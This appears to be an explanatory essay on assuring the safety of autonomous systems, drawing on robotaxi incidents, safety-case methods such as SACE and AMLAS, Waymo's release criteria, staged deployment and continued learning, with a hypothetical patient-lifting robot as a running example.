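The flood case began on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. Slowing is sensible in shallow water, but it does not help a car that cannot get through. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company narrowed the operational design domain as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding while it developed a permanent solution. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

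### Mechanisms that recur

In several of these cases the sensors had detected the hazard, so better sensors would not have been enough. Uber's car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, Cruise's camera showed the trapped pedestrian's legs, and Waymo's car recognised the flood. The software then misjudged what the object was, where it would go or what to do about it. Tesla's crashes in poor visibility are different, since the cameras may not have supplied enough information.

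A related weakness is losing track of people who are still nearby. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions, and Cruise's lost track of the woman just before the car ran her over. The collision that happened after a police officer disappeared from view may be another example. Engineers can test for this weakness by briefly hiding a person at different points in a scenario and checking whether the machine still allows for them. A care robot could have the same problem if a hand slipped under a blanket while the robot was lowering a bed rail.

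Monitors and fallbacks failed for different reasons. Tesla's visibility monitor warned too late or not at all, whereas Uber's software detected the danger but delayed its response because its developers distrusted such alarms. Cruise's fallback worked as designed for a side impact, but the car had misidentified the collision. A fallback based on a mistaken perception can be worse than none, so it matters how much harm each option would do if the perception were wrong. A robotaxi that stops on a city street might block traffic for a few minutes, while one that moves with a person underneath could kill them. On a motorway, stopping might be more dangerous than moving.

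Nearly all of the cases involved situations familiar to drivers, such as jaywalkers, low sun, roadworks, school buses and floods. Uber had trained its own operators to expect jaywalkers. The developers usually knew that such situations occurred but didn't foresee how their software would behave in them. In the terms of ISO 21448, a situation can look like a known one and still contain an unknown hazard. The Cruise accident was less familiar, because another car threw someone into the robotaxi's path, but it was still foreseeable that a person could be under a vehicle after a collision.

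### Why cases do not give rates

One accident can prove that a failure is possible, and a recurrence can prove that a remedy did not eliminate it, but neither shows how common the failure is. Waymo's 11 incidents in closed lanes last autumn would mean a failure rate of one in ten if its cars had encountered 110 closures, but one in a thousand if they had encountered 11,000. The second recall therefore doesn't show that the June update had no effect, because the failure rate could have fallen while the cars encountered more closures.

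NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage of its cars in each driving mode, which would supply part of the missing denominator for a crash rate. The agency would also need a complete count of crashes. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Which cases people hear about also depends on how they come to light. In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) cites three videos as evidence and lists no crashes. Videos like these can show what a car did, but not how often cars speed, because people don't post footage of the many times one passes a school at the right speed. Public records can also omit important information.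 Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal files raise questions about what the public can learn. Even when a system was engaged during a fatal crash, that does not by itself establish that it caused the death.

Crash rates leave out failures that do not cause a crash. Waymo's closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, so they do not count against its record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure also excludes motorways. Assessing the risk to road workers requires knowing how often the cars drive into roadworks, including when nobody is there.

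### What few reports would mean for care robots

Investigators of car accidents have sources of information that investigators of a robot accident in a nursing home may lack. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes in the Tesla visibility inquiry from mandatory crash reports or the press. In Tempe, investigators could list every change in how Uber's car classified the pedestrian because the car had recorded each one. If a lifting robot's log records only that it stopped at a force limit, nobody can tell whether the robot mistook an arm for a strap, lost sight of the arm or recognised it too late.

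Staff may also record an injury without mentioning the robot. If a resident slips from a robot's sling, the record may list only a fall, and a bruise from robot-assisted dressing may look like many other bruises on someone with thin skin. The resident may be unable to explain what happened. Press coverage does not make up for these missing records, because reporters are more likely to hear about a robotaxi accident on a public street than about an accident in a bedroom.

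Suppose a robot has injured five people and each injury has a 10% chance of appearing in a public report that names the robot. The chance that no report appears is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each injury had a 50% chance of being reported, the chance of no report would be about 3%. A lack of reports is therefore informative only if there is good reason to trust that injuries get reported.

A small number of accident reports about care robots could mean that few robots are in use, that carers intervene in time, or that the robots are too slow and weak to do much harm, so it would not be evidence that they are either safe or dangerous.

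## How the evidence is combined into a decision to release

A hospital considering a robot that lifts patients has no accident record for it, and no other single kind of evidence is enough. A trial can miss a rare drop, a proof holds only while its assumptions are true, and a carer supervising the robot may react too late. Developers therefore combine the evidence in a safety case, which the new UN rules also require for automated driving systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) ties a safety case to a specific application in a specific operating environment.

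*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the arm cannot drop a patient". The evidence might be a record of brake tests with a dummy, and the argument explains why those tests support a claim about patients. A good case also lists its assumptions, such as monthly brake inspections, and the known reasons for doubt, which engineers call defeaters. For example, if every test used a new brake, the developer has to test worn ones or narrow the claim.

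### A small safety case for a lifting robot

Suppose a developer wants to release a robot that moves patients from bed to chair on a rehabilitation ward. The main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe when a carer is in the room and the patient weighs up to 120 kilograms and can follow instructions. Three narrower claims support it, one about known hazards, one about the learned detector that finds arms and straps, and one about unanticipated situations.

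The last of these is the hardest to support, because the developer cannot test for an event nobody has thought of. The developer can argue instead that, whatever happens, the robot will not drop the patient, press on them too hard or leave them suspended.

| Claim about unanticipated situations | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| If something looks wrong before the lift, the robot does not start | Tests with wrong straps, moved chairs and unfamiliar objects | The sensors work | Testers chose the unfamiliar objects |
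| If the robot starts anyway, it cannot drop or crush the patient | Brake tests at full load, and force measurements | The patient's body tolerates the force limit | The limit comes from healthy adults |
| At any point in the lift, it can lower the patient safely | Power cuts and sensor faults at each stage of a test lift | The bed or chair stays in place | Someone may move the bed |
| A carer can finish the transfer by hand | Timed trials with ward staff | A carer is in the room | The carer may be helping someone else |

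A reviewer might ask whether the list of injuries is complete. The robot could tear out a patient's drip line during a gentle, fully supported transfer, and none of the four claims covers that. The developer could add a check for lines and tubes before each lift, or exclude patients who have them. There may be other ways to injure a patient that neither the developer nor the reviewer has thought of, so the argument reduces the problem of unanticipated situations but does not remove it.

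### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system may operate without a driver.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and met the resulting requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how serious the result would be |
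| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their checks, and the risk this leaves |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
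| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
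| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks in use and staff act on them |

Waymo sets targets before each review. The expert responsible for each method reports how the new version performed, a committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The reviewers weigh the results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single figure. No criterion has a fixed priority over the others. Missing one target seldom rules out a release, although a single event has blocked one.

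Rigid pass marks for all twelve criteria could block many sound releases. If each criterion had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound release, 46% of sound releases would fail at least one. But relying on judgement could allow Waymo to release cars with a good collision record even if they often block fire engines, and the published process has no rule against this. Waymo could reduce both problems by repeating any measurement that misses its target and blocking the release if it misses again.

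The journal version of the paper, Favaro's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2026), adds that developers could adapt the criteria to lower levels of automation. They would then also have to deal with the problems of human supervision.

### SACE and AMLAS

Waymo can draw on years of data from earlier releases. The University of York's SACE method is meant for developers starting from a concept. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate its eight stages with several machines, including a robot that works in an office building.

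Engineers first describe where the robot will work. The description must include what the walls are made of, because some laser scanners cannot detect translucent materials. Next, they look for hazardous scenarios, define how the robot must operate to avoid them, turn this into requirements and check the design against those requirements. They then look for failures that the design itself introduces. For example, if the chosen detector sometimes misses translucent walls, they might add a different type of sensor.

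The seventh stage deals with a robot that leaves the conditions it was designed for. The robot has to recognise the boundary, cross it safely and have a low-risk action ready once outside those conditions. Boundaries are often hard to recognise. For example, a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow has to decide what to do in sleet. Because sensors are slow and imprecise, engineers can build in a margin. A drone designed for winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit.

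The last stage is verification by testing, simulation or mathematical proof. The revision of 27 July 2026 mainly changes this stage's documents and model argument. Developers now write a strategy that justifies the mix of methods, a plan for the particular tests or proofs, and a log of what they did. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and does not cover safety work after deployment.

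*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a companion method for a single learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, and stresses that the final test data must not have influenced the training in any way.

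*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. It bases the detector's requirements on how a car brakes. The detector must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The paper then translates these requirements into a score that engineers can use in training. The detector's mean average precision, which reflects missed, false and misplaced detections, must be at least 0.90, including in specified levels of rain, fog and glare.

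An argument can easily go wrong in this translation. If engineers calculate the 95% over all frames together, a detector could pass even if it never recognises one sign in twenty, perhaps because branches partly cover that sign, and the car would drive through it every time. The requirement protects people only if it applies to each sign separately.

Use can also reveal hazards that were missing from the original case. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, its developers learned that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, so they had to reopen their hazard analysis.

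### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer may find it hard to tell how strong a case with dozens of claims is. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim three numbers that add up to 1. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, these are

belief = r / (r + s + W)
disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

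where W is usually 2. Their example is a learned detector of traffic cones, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. The belief is therefore 0.956, the disbelief 0.043 and the uncertainty 0.001. The researchers then increased the uncertainty by hand, because they did not know how good the test data were.

During simulated driving, software checks the detector in groups of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. Groups without violations raise the belief gradually, while a violation lowers it at once.

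Suppose two frames in a group are violations. If we ignore the uncertainty added by hand, simple counting would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The method therefore adds a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the new group's disbelief, which is 2/12 here. If the penalty moves exactly that share, the belief falls to about 0.80, and restoring it would take nearly 900 consecutive groups without a violation.

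In the simulation, the belief fell after violations and recovered slowly. But the simulator had the true position of every cone, which a real car would lack. The car's software could compare early detections with later ones made from closer up, though this would not reveal a cone that the cameras never detect.

### Criticisms and replies

Companies write safety cases for products they want to sell. In their 2023 paper on Waymo's approach, Favarò and colleagues accept Leveson's criticism that safety cases tend towards confirmation bias. Waymo responds by dividing the work among different people, though all of them work for the company. Certified safety experts who neither developed nor carried out the methods write the case, the people responsible for the methods check the description, and another reviewer looks for bias.

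Waymo (2025) announced that an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to EVMagz, the auditors examined how Waymo develops and maintains its safety case. Such an audit can show that a company follows a sound process, but not that the safety case's conclusion is right. Within about six months of the announcement, Waymo's cars had driven into floodwater and into closed motorway lanes.

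An argument can also be persuasive but wrong, as the reassuring risk assessments in Leveson's accident reports were. The best safeguard is to search deliberately for counter-evidence. Herd and Heinemann describe work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which engineers ask what event in use would contradict each claim, and then monitor for it. The lifting robot's case assumes that the bed stays in place, so the robot should record whenever it finds that the bed has moved. This method works only for claims that somebody thought to write down. Nurses and patients should therefore be among the reviewers, since they may know about dangers that engineers overlook, such as drip lines.

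Patients and nurses also have a stake in how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues note that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. They want developers to document and communicate the basis for the judgement.

The objection that confidence numbers are invented is partly right about the cone example. The calculation treats the share of cones detected as the degree of belief in a claim about performance, but the two are different. Detecting 2,334 of 2,440 cones is overwhelming support for the claim that the detector finds at least 90% of cones and strong evidence against the claim that it finds at least 97%, yet the formula gives a belief of 0.956 in both. The penalty is also a design choice, so the result is more useful as a warning that something has changed than as a probability that the claim is true.

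Developers can partly answer this objection by showing how the decision depends on the numbers they had to guess. If a small change in one guess would reverse the decision, they need more evidence before release. They can also decide without an overall number, as Waymo does, but then an outsider cannot check how the reviewers weighed the evidence.

Published criteria help with that, but Waymo's help only partly because the company did not publish its targets. Readers can see that it counts stranded cars, but not how many it tolerates. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum values. That is reasonable for an industry standard, but a company can still publish its own targets before a review, which would make it harder to relax them after a poor result.

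### Release in stages

Waymo's Safety Board also decides how to release a new version. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide the miles between cities. A mileage cap limits the harm if the predicted crash rate is too low. If Waymo expected 0.7 injury crashes per million miles but the true rate was 7, a fleet limited to 200,000 miles would have one or two such crashes, while a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have about 35.

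Waymo introduced motorway driving in stages. In January 2024 it planned to carry only employees at first, in Phoenix, according to Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways 'in the coming weeks'*. Public rides followed in November 2025 in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A year later Waymo offered motorway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

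These stages did not prevent the repeated incidents in closed lanes. One reason may be that a small fleet encounters rare problems too infrequently. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* cites Waymo's figure of more than 10,000 construction zones a day across all road types. At that rate, a mistake that happens once in 100,000 zones would occur about every ten days. In a pilot fleet that passed 50 zones a day, it would occur less than once every five years on average.

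Widening the operational design domain can also undermine an assumption that was sound before, such as the assumption that Waymo's remote staff can advise a car in time. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), a transport journalist explains that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. A car covers about 31 metres a second at that speed, so advice that arrives in time on a city street may be too late on a motorway. The reviewers therefore need to re-examine the remote service as well as the driving software. After California approved a wider domain in November 2025, Waymo also had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to another state agency for approval.

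The maker of the lifting robot could start with one robot on one ward, where a carer keeps a hand on the controls. At 20 transfers a day, 3,000 transfers would take 150 days. If no patient lost support in that time, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 1,000 transfers. Ten robots could then complete 30,000 transfers in the next 150 days, and a hundred could complete 300,000 in the 150 days after that. Each stage would support a limit ten times stricter than the one before. The maker would have to count a transfer as a failure whenever a carer rescued it, because otherwise the record would be evidence only that the robot is safe with an alert carer.

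### When to withdraw a system

A release plan also needs conditions for stopping. Waymo's field safety staff can suspend all or part of the service, and the company has sometimes acted quickly. Fox Business reported that Waymo narrowed the operating conditions of every affected car on the same day as the April flood incident.

Waymo described its May pause on motorways as a proactive decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In November it paused only after California's ban, despite the 11 incidents in closed lanes that autumn. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed the state's action as firmer than before. Waymo may have judged that the risk was still acceptable, or its threshold for stopping may have been too high. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company has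 not published the threshold.

The lifting robot's maker could promise to stop all transfers if any patient loses support or if the same fault returns after a repair. A hospital could hold the maker to this promise even if the average injury rate still looked good.

### Updates

An update changes the system that the safety case describes, so developers have to work out which claims still hold. If the maker of the lifting robot retrains its detector, the brake tests remain valid but the detector tests do not. The ward trial supports the new version only if the maker can show that the change has made nothing worse.

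Waymo reviews each combination of hardware and software before release. It compares the predicted collisions with those of earlier versions, and uses older driving data only where the behaviour is still relevant. Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage for every update. Paterson and colleagues add that even an unchanged detector may perform worse on a smaller computer because it stores the model's numbers less precisely, so engineers have to repeat the verification on the computer that will go into the car.

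Testing only the changed part is not enough, as Waymo's school-bus failures showed. A safety case can help if it records which components each claim depends on, because developers would then know to re-examine every claim affected by a change.

Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers of large language models can change them without notice. A robot that uses such a model to understand spoken requests could behave differently from one day to the next, even though its developer had changed nothing. The developer would need either a fixed version from the supplier or a design in which no misunderstanding can cause harm.

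### Continued learning

Robots that learn after every transfer soon differ from the version the developer tested and from one another. If a hundred robots run the same frozen model, developers can pool 300,000 transfers as evidence about it. If each robot learns separately, it has a record of only 3,000 transfers, made by a series of slightly different versions. Developers can deal with this in three main ways.

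| Approach | What can change in use | What the safety case relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the model | Nothing until the next update | Tests of the released version | The robot repeats a mistake until its maker corrects it |
| Learning within fixed bounds | Behaviour inside limits that learning cannot alter | Tests or proofs of the limits | The limits cover only hazards that engineers considered |
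| Re-checking during operation | Anything that passes a new check | The quality of the automatic check | The check may rest on a wrong picture of the surroundings |

Freezing the model makes the evidence easiest to interpret, and AMLAS mainly addresses models trained before release. Letting a model keep learning within set limits suits tasks in which people's needs or preferences differ. A feeding robot could learn how someone likes their food picked up while the limits on its speed and force near the face stay fixed. But a robot that obeys both limits could still learn to offer the next bite too early, while the person is swallowing. The developer would have to add a limit on timing, and then look for other ways the permitted learning could cause harm.

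The European research project RoboSAPIENS is developing the third approach. Its robots monitor themselves and their surroundings, analyse any change, plan an adaptation and carry it out. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes an added step, called Legitimate, that checks each planned adaptation against the safety requirements before the robot uses it. If a wheel begins to slip, for example, a robot might plan to take corners more slowly, and the software would first check that this is safe.

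The protection depends on how good the tests in that step are. *UAMTERS* (2026) therefore assesses tests by planting faults in a robot's software and measuring how well the tests detect them. Tests that catch 90 of 100 planted faults are better than tests that catch 60, though real faults may differ from the planted ones. The approach is still experimental. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes the project as being in its early phase and proposes a way to test whether self-steering ships choose and verify suitable adaptations.

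Re-checking could help a robot respond to changes that its developers did not foresee, which neither a frozen model nor fixed bounds can do alone. But the check relies on requirements and models that people wrote in advance. If a robot's map shows a clear floor where an oxygen tube lies, the software may approve a new route across the tube. In Europe, a learned safety function that keeps changing would also need outside assessment before sale. For a robot that lifts people, developers would currently make the strongest case for release by keeping the brake, the force limits and the detector fixed between updates, and allowing learning only where the worst possible result is an inconvenience.
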